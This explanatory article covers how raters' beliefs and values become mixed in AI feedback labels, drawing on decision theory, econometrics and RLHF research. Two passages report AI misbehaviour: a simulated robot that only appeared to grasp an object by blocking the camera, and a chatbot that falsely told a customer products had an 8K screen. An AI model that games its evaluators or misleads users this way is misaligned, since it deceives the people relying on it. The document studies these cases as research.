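# Separating what people believe from what they value in human feedback data

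## How one choice mixes a belief with a value

Human feedback data are records of people judging an AI system's outputs, usually by picking the better of two. Companies that build chatbots pay people called raters to make these picks, or labels, and then train their models to produce the kind of output that raters pick. A label depends on both how much the rater values the possible results of each option and how likely the rater thinks those results are, although the method assumes that it shows what the rater wants. For example, a rater may pick an answer that recommends rest over one that recommends exercise because they dislike exercise, or because they mistakenly believe that rest works better.

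Economists have worked on this problem for decades, because they too infer what people want from what they choose. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) points out that when people have partial information, their choices may fit many different combinations of values and beliefs. Economists have mostly dealt with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's probabilities equal the true ones. Manski thought this assumption "implausible in the extreme" in many settings. A teenager estimating what a degree will pay faces the same inference problem as labour economists, who disagree with one another about the answer. A rater comparing two answers about back pain is hardly more likely to know the true probabilities.

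### Expected utility and subjective probability

The standard account of how values and beliefs combine is expected utility theory. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $U(o)$ measures how much the person values outcome $o$, and $P_A(o)$ is the probability of that outcome if the person does $A$. The theory recommends the act with the highest total.

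The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has utility 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

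Changing either the belief or the utilities can reverse that choice. If the walker thinks the chance of rain is only 0.4, leaving the umbrella is worth 6, so the walker leaves it. The walker also leaves it if the chance of rain stays at 0.6 but the utilities change, as they do in the encyclopedia, to 4 for dry and burdened, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The order of the three outcomes is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now wins by 4.4 to 4. Utilities therefore have to represent the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order, and only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. A neighbour who sees the walker set off without an umbrella cannot tell whether the walker thinks rain is unlikely or doesn't much mind getting wet.

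The probabilities in the formula are usually subjective, meaning that they measure how confident the person is, whether or not that confidence is justified. Economists often justify the theory by citing axioms that Leonard Savage published in 1954. These axioms require a person's ranking of acts to be consistent in certain ways, and they imply that the person maximises expected utility. Manski points out that the axioms don't restrict what the person believes. For example, someone who is certain that it never rains on Tuesdays can satisfy all of them.

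The theory describes real people only roughly, and even as advice it has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), in a survey of the theory's rivals, lists the main challenges as infinite value, goods that are not easily compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Research on feedback data mostly needs less from the theory, just a way to write $U$ and $P$ as separate quantities.

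### What "preference" means

The word "preference" blurs the separation between beliefs and values. In ordinary speech, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can mean a comparative evaluation, a favouring of one thing over another, or a ranking of choices. Machine-learning researchers commonly use it for the label itself, so they call a file of raters' picks "preference data". Decision theorists often use it for a ranking of actions. Manski, following economists who apply expected utility, reserves it for outcomes.

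The sections below use "preference" in the outcome sense, which is the useful one for this subject. A preference is how much a person values different outcomes, apart from how likely the person thinks they are. The act of picking is called a choice or a label. Under the other usage, the walker who leaves the umbrella behind has a "preference" for leaving it, and a better weather forecast would change that preference without changing anything the walker cares about.

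People may choose something only because they believe it leads to an outcome they value. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person choosing between stretches of chess play. The person cares only about winning, but may keep picking the stretches in which the opponent loses a queen because they believe this makes a win more likely. A system that recorded queen captures as the person's goal would mistake that belief for a preference.

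### From scores to labels to a reward model

People are not perfectly consistent, and a rater who sees the same pair twice may answer differently. Random utility models allow for this by adding a random term to the score of each option and supposing that the person picks whichever total is higher. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace such choice models to research on how people tell sensory stimuli apart and on how they choose between modes of urban transport. If the random terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the standard Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing A over B takes a simple form:

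$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Economists call this the logit rule, and in machine learning it is usually called the Bradley-Terry model. Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can reveal differences between scores but not their absolute levels.

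The random term covers slips and wavering, but not false beliefs. A rater who overestimates the benefits of rest will overrate rest every time, and if many raters share the misconception, they will all err in the same direction. Hiring more of them averages out the slips, but the effect of the misconception remains in the score $r$.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses such labels to train a language model. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect raters' comparisons of its answers and fit a reward model, typically a language model altered to output a single number for each answer. Fitting minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the comparisons, which means finding the scores that make the observed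 labels most probable under the logit rule. This step has no separate term for what the rater believed. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot, alongside imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

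### Two raters, one label

A small example with invented numbers shows what follows from that omission. Two raters compare an answer that advises a patient to rest (A) with one that advises exercise (B). Both value recovery at 1 and score each answer by its expected utility, which is the chance they think the advice has of working minus the discomfort of following it. Rest actually works 40% of the time and exercise 70%. Rater 1 believes these rates are swapped and does not much mind exercise. Rater 2 knows the true rates and hates exercise.

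| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that rest works | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Believed chance that exercise works | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Discomfort of exercise | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Score of A (rest) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Score of B (exercise) | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 |
| Gap in favour of A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of choosing A | 60% | 60% |
| Gap in favour of A, once told the facts | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.4 |
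| Chance of choosing A, once told the facts | 48% | 60% |

Before the two raters learn the true rates, they behave identically, so no number of further labels on this pair could tell them apart. This is an example of a general limit on what choices can reveal. Once they learn the rates, rater 1 favors B and rater 2 still favors A. Rater 1's shift looks small only because the logit rule is noisy when the gaps are a few tenths. If both raters were ten times as sensitive to the gap, rater 1 would go from choosing A 98% of the time to 27%.

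Suppose a developer knows that exercise works better and decides to correct the data. Reversing every label that favours rest would fix rater 1's mistake, but it would also override rater 2, who knew the facts and had a reason for choosing rest. Leaving every label alone would preserve rater 1's mistake. Because the two raters gave identical labels, the developer cannot tell from the labels alone which one to reverse.

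The two raters would also disagree if the options changed. If they were offered an exercise programme that is just as effective but causes no discomfort, rater 2 would switch to exercise by a margin of 0.3, while rater 1, still misinformed, would stay with rest by 0.2. This matters as much as the choice between the original options because a reward model is supposed to score answers that no rater has seen.

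Training can also amplify a mild preference. A reward model fitted to these labels would learn a gap of about 0.4 in favour of rest, and so might reflect both rater 2's dislike and the factual error of rater 1, who would lean the other way if they knew the facts. In the formula Zeng and colleagues give for the ideal result of the final training step under the usual penalty, each answer's original probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If the model began by giving the two answers equally often and $\beta$ were 0.1 (again an invented figure), it would end up recommending rest 98% of the time.

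### Four beliefs that can enter a label

Rater 1 was mistaken about medicine. Raters also hold beliefs about the AI system itself and about what its output will lead to. Four kinds of belief are worth distinguishing because errors in them call for different remedies.

The most familiar of these beliefs are about how the world works. In another example from Marklund and Van Roy, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly, and a rater compares two short paths. A rater who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, picks the path that goes left. A rater who thinks the left side is a dead end picks the other path, even though it has taken the robot twice as long so far. Both raters want the robot to reach the treasure quickly and disagree only about how the grid is laid out.

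Raters also form beliefs about what will follow from an output. Whether advice is good depends on what happens after someone acts on it, but raters normally judge it before then. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this judging by foresight. In one of their simulated shopping conversations, a chatbot told a customer that two products had the 8K screen the customer wanted, when neither did. A customer who believes this expects to be pleased with the purchase, and so has good reason to rate the conversation highly. These beliefs overlap with beliefs about the world, since rater 1 was also predicting what rest would do, but they differ in that the output being judged can itself produce them. The wording of an answer may change a rater's forecast, even though it has no effect on the recovery rate of back patients.

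A rater can also be wrong about what the AI actually did. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots from people's comparisons of video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators were right to want the object grasped but wrong to believe that it had been. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a more general remedy. If researchers knew that the evaluator believed the hand had closed on the object, they could credit the approval to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the object. Lang and Forré add that a full view is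 sometimes not enough, because a rater may see every line of a mathematical proof and still lack the skill to tell whether it is correct.

Beliefs about how capable the AI is are easier to overlook. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) imagine a rater comparing two drives to the same destination, a quick one along the edge of a cliff and a longer one that avoids it. If the car can repeat the cliff drive flawlessly, the quick route is better. If its steering is a little unreliable, a label in favour of the quick route could teach it to drive off the edge. The sensible label therefore depends on how well the car will drive after training. That is harder to find out than a recovery rate, because the trained car does not exist yet when the rater labels the drives.

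Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs change labels. Participants first watched a video of a simulated self-driving car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of the car driving legally, with one clip faster and the other more cautious. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, and the group with no video did not differ significantly from either of the others. A crash video might also make people more nervous about driving in general, but the crash group's written comments on the car's skills were more negative, which suggests that the video had at least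 changed what they thought of this particular car.

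## Theory: what choices alone can and cannot reveal

Dandekar and colleagues could trace a difference in labels to a belief about the car because they had planted that belief themselves. Researchers usually have only the choices and must infer beliefs and values from them. They can recover a quantity only if it is identified, meaning that unlimited data of the kind they have would determine its value instead of leaving several that fit equally well.

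### Fair offers and shrewd ones

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another, the responder. They split the money as proposed if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Proposers often offer half. Experimental economists have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness, but Manski shows that a selfish proposer might make the same offer.

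He considers two kinds of proposer. With $K$ dollars to divide and an offer of $c$, a selfish proposer values only the $K-c$ left over. A fair-minded one values the product of the two payoffs, $(K-c)c$, which is largest when they are equal. Either kind may hold one of three beliefs about the chance that the responder accepts:

- The optimistic belief is $\tfrac12 + c/K$, which starts at one half for an offer of nothing and reaches certainty at an even split.
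- The intermediate belief is $c/(K-c)$, which starts at zero and also reaches certainty at an even split.
- The pessimistic belief is $c/K$, which reaches certainty only when the proposer gives everything away.

A refusal is worth nothing to anyone, so each proposer maximises the value of an accepted offer times the chance of acceptance. For the selfish optimist this is $(K-c)(\tfrac12 + c/K)$. Its slope is $\tfrac12 - 2c/K$, which falls to zero at $c = K/4$, so this proposer offers a quarter of $K$. With the intermediate belief, the selfish proposer's expected payoff is $(K-c)\cdot c/(K-c) = c$, which rises with the offer until acceptance is certain at $K/2$. Offering more than that only lowers the payoff, so this proposer offers half. The selfish pessimist maximises $(K-c)c/K$, which also peaks at $K/2$. Apart from the constant, this is the formula for fairness, so here a pessimistic belief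 has the same effect as a preference for equality. The fair-minded pessimist maximises $(K-c)c^2/K$ and offers two thirds.

With \$12 to divide, the six types make these offers:

| | Optimistic | Intermediate | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | \$3 | \$6 | \$6 |
| Fair-minded | \$6 | \$6 | \$8 |

Four of the six offer an even split, and two of those four are selfish. Uneven offers are a little more informative. As long as larger offers are more likely to be accepted, a fair-minded proposer has no reason to offer less than half, so an offer of \$3 points to selfishness. But an offer of \$8 could also come from a selfish proposer who thinks responders refuse anything less.

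### Students who seem not to care about earnings

Economists who resolve this ambiguity by assuming rational expectations can reach a definite but false conclusion about what people want. Manski (1993), in *Adolescent Econometricians*, gives an example in which young people choose between work and further schooling. They enrol if the earnings gain they expect from schooling over working straight away, plus their liking for school, is greater than zero. Schooling pays more for abler students. Students can see what earlier graduates earned on average but not how able those graduates were, so they all expect to earn that average.

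An economist who studies these students knows each one's ability and assumes that the students also know what schooling pays someone like them. If they cared about earnings, the economist reasons, abler students would enrol more often. The economist therefore fits the model

$$P(\text{enrol} \mid z) = \Phi(\pi_0 + \pi_1 z)$$

where $z$ is ability and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, and treats $\pi_1$ as a measure of how strongly students respond to earnings. In fact $\pi_1$ measures only how much the liking for school varies with ability. If it doesn't vary, $\pi_1$ is zero and the economist concludes that students are indifferent to money. Yet if graduates' pay rose across the board, more of these students would enrol.

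Experience may not correct students who overestimate what schooling would earn them. If more able people like school more, those who enrol will be more able than average. Each generation will then see graduates earn what it expected, even though the average young person would earn less with the same schooling.

In a comment published with Manski's chapter, Eric Hanushek objected that the model relied heavily on tastes for schooling and that many of its results seemed to disappear if those tastes did not vary systematically. The objection is fair for the self-confirming error, which does depend on abler students liking school more. But the mistake made by the economist studying the students is clearest when tastes are unrelated to ability.

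### Trading probability against utility

Both examples rely on a single choice from each person. With many choices by the same person, Savage's theorem seems to offer a way to separate beliefs from values. If the choices satisfy Savage's axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, provided that the utility of each outcome is the same in every state of the world. A state is a complete way things might turn out, such as rain or no rain.

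Everything depends on that proviso. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of state $s$, and $u(f(s))$ the utility of what act $f$ yields in that state. Take any other probabilities $q(s)$ that give every state some chance. Then

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) \;=\; \sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(f(s))\right]$$

The bracket on the right is a new, state-dependent utility function. If we multiply the probability of a state by some factor and divide the utilities in that state by the same factor, the expected utility of every act stays the same, and so does every choice.

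Suppose the walker from the umbrella example doesn't care whether they win \$10 if it rains or \$10 if it stays dry, and feels the same about every other prize. The walker may think rain has a chance of one half and find money equally useful in either weather. Or the walker may think the chance is one third and find money twice as useful in the rain, when a taxi is worth paying for. Both explanations fit the choices, because one third times 2 equals two thirds times 1, and no further bets on the weather can tell them apart.

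Either account works for predicting more bets of this kind, but their predictions differ once the person learns the facts, as they did for the two raters. If the true chance of rain is one half, the first walker stays indifferent on learning it, whereas the second now clearly prefers the prize that pays out in the rain. Labels can be ambiguous in the same way. A rater who marks down an answer telling a patient to wait may think serious illness is likely, or may think it unlikely but care far more about good advice when the illness is serious.

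Savage included two axioms meant to keep utility independent of the state. Roughly, one requires that a person who prefers one prize to another outright also prefers it as the prize in any event they consider possible. The other requires that the size of the prize does not affect which event they would rather bet on. These axioms rule out someone whose preference between ice cream and soup reverses with the weather. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) explains that they don't rule out the rescaling, because they restrict only choices and the rescaled utilities generate the same choices. The separate stipulation that utility is the same in every state does rule it out.

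Critics think the theorem does not justify this stipulation. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls it a convention that "lacks choice-behavioral implications". *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that no test could show whether the probabilities in Savage's model are the person's actual beliefs. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler offer an economic reason for singling out one set of probabilities. A researcher would not need such a reason if the choices already singled out one set.

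The statisticians and philosophers Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made the same criticism with an example about currencies. Suppose that a pound will be worth either one dollar or two, and that someone is indifferent between a bet that pays a dollar in the first case and one that pays a dollar in the second. An analyst who assumes that a dollar is equally valuable in both cases infers that the person thinks them equally likely. But a pound is worth twice as many dollars in the second case, so for small stakes the person would rather win a pound in that case. An analyst who assumes that a pound is equally valuable in both cases therefore infers that the person gives the first case a probability of only one third. The belief inferred from the same choices depends on which currency the analyst assumes has constant value.

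Jacques Drèze, another economist, found a way around this problem when people can influence which state occurs. Suppose an action raises the chance of the first of two states from one half to three quarters. The rescaling that turned the original chances into one third and two thirds would turn the new ones, three quarters and one quarter, into one half and one third. Those don't add up to 1, so the alternative account fails. Baccelli proves that no alternative works if the person's actions can produce at least as many sets of probabilities as there are states, with none of the sets a mixture of the others. The proof still assumes that the utility of an outcome may depend on the state but not on the act, which cannot be checked by observing choices.

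Baccelli also shows that beliefs can sometimes be recovered from the choices of people who cannot affect the outcome, if they don't maximise expected utility. Someone who judges each option by the most pessimistic of several plausible probabilities in effect uses different probabilities for different options, which can again rule out the rescaling. But the recovered probabilities may mix what the person believes with how much they dislike uncertainty. If people maximise expected utility and cannot affect the outcome, their beliefs still can't be recovered from their choices alone.

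### Choices over time

Many real decisions affect what happens next. Economists study them with dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person chooses repeatedly from a short list of actions and each choice changes the situation they face later. In a typical example, a woman decides each year whether to work, knowing that her decision may affect her household's future income.

The first results about such models were discouraging. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, credit the economist John Rust (1994) with showing that choices cannot identify these models when the future has no fixed end. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) then worked out exactly how much remains undetermined. Both results hold even under rational expectations.

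Counting the unknowns shows why. Suppose there are three income levels and two actions, working and staying at home. If behaviour is the same every year, the data contain three numbers, the chance of working at each income level. There are six unknown utilities, one for each combination of income and action, so researchers usually set the utility of staying at home to zero and estimate the other three. Unknown beliefs add twelve more quantities, two for each combination, because the woman's probabilities for next year's three income levels must sum to one.

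An and colleagues find extra equations in the way choices change as a deadline approaches. Under a logit model with random influences on each choice, the log odds of working in year $t$ at income $x$ are

$$\log\frac{p_t(\text{work}\mid x)}{p_t(\text{home}\mid x)} = u(x,\text{work})-u(x,\text{home})+\beta\sum_{x'}\big[s(x'\mid x,\text{work})-s(x'\mid x,\text{home})\big]V_{t+1}(x')$$

Here $s(x'\mid x,a)$ is the believed chance of moving to income $x'$ after action $a$, $V_{t+1}(x')$ is the value of having that income next year, and $\beta$ is the discount factor, the weight on next year relative to this one. Because the utilities don't change from year to year, subtracting one year's equation from the next removes them and leaves the beliefs and the changes in future value. The researcher can write those changes in terms of beliefs and later choice probabilities and, with enough years of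 data, solve for the beliefs first and then the utilities.

If a woman works partly because she thinks it will raise her household's later income, that motive weakens as she nears retirement and has fewer years left to benefit. In her last year before retirement, the motive is gone, so her choice reflects only how she feels about working.

The proof needs all of the following assumptions, where $J$ is the number of states:

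| Assumption | Its role |
|---|---|
| People maximise expected utility over time, and the researcher knows how heavily they discount the future | Links choices to utilities and beliefs |
| Random influences add to the utility of each action, are independent across actions and periods, and follow a known distribution | Converts choice frequencies into differences in value |
| Those influences do not affect which state comes next | Lets the researcher treat the next state separately from the noise |
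| Beliefs are valid probabilities and never change | Makes different years comparable |
| People think that at least two actions have sufficiently different consequences | Makes the equations solvable |
| Choice probabilities vary enough over at least $2J$ consecutive periods | Supplies enough equations |
| The researcher already knows what people believe about one action in one state | Anchors the other beliefs |
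| One action has a utility of zero in every state | Anchors the utilities |

The basic proof also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs and preferences. An extension allows several types of people if the researcher knows how many types there are and nobody changes type. The types must also behave differently enough, and some pattern in their later choices must rise or fall steadily from one type to the next.

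The most important assumptions are that beliefs do not change and that one of them is known in advance. If people learn as they go, a change in their choices could reflect new beliefs as well as a nearer deadline, and the subtraction no longer isolates either. One belief must be known because the choice equations determine only differences between beliefs. An and colleagues acknowledge that if that belief is unknown, different values for it would fit equally well. The known noise distribution is also important because it puts utilities in every state on the same scale. Without it, a weak response to incentives in one state could mean either that little is at stake there or that people choose more erratically.

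More prior knowledge can replace some of the data. If the researcher knows all the beliefs about one action, $J+1$ periods are enough. Observing the final period also helps, because nobody has to forecast anything in it. If there is no final period, An and colleagues need a second state variable, such as some feature of the wider economy, to recover beliefs about the first. People must forecast the second variable correctly, it must move independently of the first, and utility must be linear in it. It must also take at least two more values than the first and vary enough to make the equations solvable. The researcher also has to know all the beliefs about one action and set that action's utility to zero.

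### What the method found about women's work

An and colleagues applied the method to 1,767 women aged 39 to 60 in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. They divided household income into low (up to \$17,000), medium, and high (above \$150,000). They supplied the known belief by assuming that high-income households in which the wife works forecast their income correctly.

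The estimated beliefs were far from the actual probabilities. Among medium-income households where the wife did not work, 92.1% still had a medium income the following year, but the estimated belief was 55.6%. Low-income households where the wife did not work appeared to think they had a 25.2% chance of a high income a year later, but the actual figure was 0.2%. In the journal version, *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, An, Hu and Xiao (2021) also conclude that workers do not have rational expectations about income.

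It is hard to believe that poor households saw a one-in-four chance of their income rising from under \$17,000 to over \$150,000 in a year. The estimates for high-income households are also odd. The model assumes that these households forecast perfectly if the wife works, but implies that if she doesn't, they put their chance of staying rich at 24.5% when it is really 75.6%. Some of this may be real misjudgement. But the model leaves out hours of work, husbands' decisions about work and differences in beliefs between households, and the estimated beliefs probably reflect some of the effects of these factors.

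The study's simulation of behaviour under correct beliefs supports this caution. At age 55, the chance of working would rise from 45.9% to 47.5% for low-income women and from 63.0% to 64.6% for medium-income women, and fall from 65.0% to 61.2% for high-income women. If such large changes in belief change the chance of working by only a few percentage points, a small error in the model of behaviour could produce a large error in the inferred beliefs.

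An and colleagues also estimated utilities much more precisely than beliefs in computer simulations, where they knew the true values. Even with 2,500 simulated people, the standard errors on some believed probabilities were about 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the simulated people held false beliefs but the researchers imposed rational expectations, the estimated utilities were off by 22% to 40%, and larger samples didn't help. Allowing for false beliefs may therefore be worthwhile for someone who mainly wants to know what people value, even if the estimates of the beliefs themselves remain imprecise.

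### When rationality is also unknown

All of this assumes that people choose sensibly given what they believe. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption as well. They describe behaviour as the result of a reward function, which scores states and actions by how much the person values them, and a planner, whatever process turns those values into actions. False beliefs, haste and bad habits are all part of the planner.

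Any behaviour then fits many combinations of the two. The walker who leaves the umbrella at home and gets soaked may want to stay dry and have misjudged the weather. Or the walker may be a perfect planner whose only goal is to do exactly what they did. The walker may also have no goals and act from a fixed script. The walker may even want the opposite of what a rational person acting this way would want, and reliably pick the worst means of getting it.

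Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations does not eliminate these alternatives, silly as they sound. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The perfect planner and the fixed script add only a few lines to that description, so they are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. The sensible account, with real goals and particular mistakes, may well be longer.

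The result still allows for added assumptions, and even fairly modest ones can help a lot. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) considered a person who plans the same way across many tasks and whose goals the researcher knows in some of them. Those tasks provide evidence about how the person plans, which the researcher can use to infer their goals in the other tasks. A single task with a known goal is enough to refute the claim that someone always picks the worst means. If the person behaves differently when the goal changes, that also refutes the claim that they follow a fixed script. Another option is to assume that people are roughly rational.

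The assumption that mistakes carry over from one task to another is doubtful for raters. A person who judges cooking advice well may have badly mistaken beliefs about medicine, so tasks with known goals would have to cover the subjects for which the raters' labels will be used.

### Bounding beliefs instead of choosing them

A researcher who can't defend a particular assumption about raters' beliefs may still be willing to limit how wrong those beliefs could be. The two raters who compared rest with exercise both favoured rest by 0.4, although the true success rates were 40% for rest and 70% for exercise. If each believed rate is within 10 percentage points of the truth, the discomfort of exercise must be between 0.5 and 0.9 to explain the label. Even a discomfort of 0.5 outweighs exercise's true advantage of 0.3, so either rater would still favour rest after learning the facts, and the developer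 should leave the label alone. If the beliefs may be wrong by up to 30 points, the discomfort could be from 0.1 to 1.3, and the developer can no longer tell what an informed rater would choose.

*Robust identification of investor beliefs* (Chen, Hansen and Hansen, 2020) develops a general version of this approach for investors. It represents beliefs by a weight $N$ on each possible event. A weight of 2 means that investors treat the event as twice as likely as it really is. The weights must average 1, and asset prices must be consistent with the weighted probabilities and the investors' preferences. Many sets of weights usually satisfy these conditions, so the method limits their relative entropy, the average of $N\log N$. This is zero when beliefs are correct and grows as they move away from the truth. The method then finds the highest and lowest values that the remaining beliefs allow for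 any given forecast.

Chen and colleagues tried this on American stock and bond returns from 1954 to 2016. Economists often explain high average stock returns by supposing that investors are extremely averse to risk. Chen and colleagues instead fixed risk aversion at a low value and calculated how wrong investors' beliefs would have to be to explain the returns. The least distorted beliefs that fitted the data had a relative entropy of 0.0284 per quarter, about the same as believing that a fair coin lands heads 62% of the time. With a distortion of that size, it takes roughly six years of data to halve the chance of wrongly rejecting rational expectations in a statistical test, so investors could hold such beliefs for a long time before the evidence clearly contradicted them.

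The beliefs closest to the truth were pessimistic. High dividends relative to share prices tend to come before high returns. The market was in this condition 27% of the time in the data, but only 4% of the time in the long run under the estimated beliefs. Chen and colleagues leave open whether errors of this size are plausible. The calculation also depends on the low risk aversion they chose, partly for convenience. It shows which beliefs would go with that preference but doesn't establish that investors have it.

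The same trade-off appears when preferences are also unknown. Chen, Hansen and Hansen (2024), in *Robust inference for moment condition models without rational expectations*, describe the limit on relative entropy as a way to "bound irrationality", and their method gives a range of possible preferences as well as beliefs. A tighter limit narrows both ranges, but if it is too tight, no beliefs fit the data. They also show that some popular distance measures are poor at detecting certain kinds of distorted belief, a problem that relative entropy avoids.

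Using this approach on raters would need one further change, because its weights cannot represent a belief in something impossible. They can make a real possibility seem more or less likely, but zero times any weight is still zero. The method would therefore exclude the rater who thought a robot could leave one side of the grid and reappear on the other. For beliefs the method does cover, even a few survey answers can narrow the range, because Chen and colleagues can require the permitted beliefs to match the forecasts people report.

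## Surveys and games that measure expectations alongside choices

The most direct way to learn what people expect is to ask them. Many economists now ask people for probabilities and use the answers in the choice model instead of assuming what people believe. *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) reviews this work and repeats Manski's argument that it lets researchers assume only that people report their beliefs faithfully, not that those beliefs are accurate. This assumption is weaker, since someone can faithfully report a false belief, but it can still fail.

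### From a stated probability to a preference

Asking about beliefs can correct the estimate for one of the two raters who compared rest with exercise. Both favoured rest by 0.4. If $d$ is the discomfort of exercise, that gap equals the rater's believed chance that rest works, minus the believed chance that exercise works, plus $d$. A researcher who assumes that both raters know the true rates solves $0.4 - 0.7 + d = 0.4$ and gets a discomfort of 0.7 for each. This is right for rater 2 but far too high for rater 1. If rater 1 reports believing that rest works 70% of the time and exercise 50%, the equation becomes $0.7 - 0.5 + d = 0.4$, and $d$ falls to its correct value of 0.2.

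With noisy choices from many people, researchers make the same substitution inside a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed choices under a given set of preferences. Koşar and O'Dea explain the method with a model of work and saving over a lifetime. For a single choice under the logit rule, it has four steps:

1. Write the expected utility of each option, keeping the person's probabilities $P_i$ separate from the utilities $u_\theta$. The utilities depend on unknown preferences $\theta$.
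2. Put the expected utilities into the logit rule to get the probability that person $i$ picks option $a$:

$$\Pr(a \mid \theta, P_i)=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_o P_i(o\mid a)\,u_\theta(o)\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(\sum_o P_i(o\mid b)\,u_\theta(o)\right)}$$

3. Fill in $P_i$. Under rational expectations, the researcher uses the frequencies with which the outcomes really occur. With survey data, the researcher uses the person's own answers.
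4. Multiply the probabilities of everyone's actual choices together, and search for the $\theta$ that makes the product largest.

Only the third step changes, but it can change the conclusions a great deal. In the lifetime model, people weight next year's wellbeing by their patience times their chance of being alive to enjoy it. Someone who saves little may be impatient or expect to die young, and a weight of 0.88 could come from either. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey, therefore asks people for the percent chance that they will live to 75. Koşar and O'Dea describe a 2014 study by Wang of smokers, who underestimate how much smoking shortens their lives. Smokers look much less patient in a model that assumes they know the risk than in one that uses their own expectations, because the first model counts some of the effect of their false belief as a preference.

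Assuming rational expectations can also reverse a policy recommendation. Kapor and colleagues (2020) found that parents in an American school district had mistaken beliefs about their children's chances of admission. Given those beliefs, switching to a system that did not reward strategic applications would have made families better off. A planner who assumed rational expectations would have concluded that the switch would make them worse off.

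Koşar and O'Dea note that answers to probability questions bunch at 0%, 50% and 100%, and that "50%" may be a rounded figure or a way of saying "I don't know". Rounding alone can distort the preferences that researchers infer. Suppose the walker with the umbrella thinks the chance of rain is 60% but says 50%. At 50%, leaving the umbrella is worth as much as taking it, so a researcher who takes the answer literally expects the walker to take it half the time. When the walker takes it every day, the researcher will overestimate how much the walker dislikes getting wet. Some researchers model the rounding to estimate the belief that probably lies behind each answer.

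Stated beliefs also reflect what people believed on the day of the survey. A researcher who uses them to predict behaviour under a new policy has to assume that the policy won't change those beliefs, unless the model also covers how people form them.

### Splitting ten euros

Manski showed that selfish and fair-minded proposers in the ultimatum game can make the same offer if their beliefs about refusal differ. In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) tried to tell them apart by asking proposers how they expected responders to react. They ran the game in March 2004 with members of an internet panel that represents the Dutch population. Each of 377 proposers chose one of eight ways to divide €10 with an anonymous responder. The options left out the even split so that every proposer had to favor one side. The 335 responders said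 in advance which of the eight offers they would accept.

After proposers made their offers, Bellemare and colleagues asked roughly half of them how many people out of 100 would accept each offer, and asked the rest how many would refuse it. The researchers did not pay for accurate estimates, citing earlier studies in which such payments made no significant difference.

The average beliefs were far from the truth. The last column gives the model's estimates for its reference group of proposers, corrected for the wording of the question. No personal characteristic shifted these figures by more than about 7 points.

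| Offer to responder | Responders who accepted | Proposers' estimated belief |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 5% | 11% |
| €1.50 | 15% | 31% |
| €3.00 | 32% | 42% |
| €4.50 | 93% | 54% |
| €5.50 | 91% | 59% |
| €7.00 | 68% | 49% |
| €8.50 | 58% | 44% |
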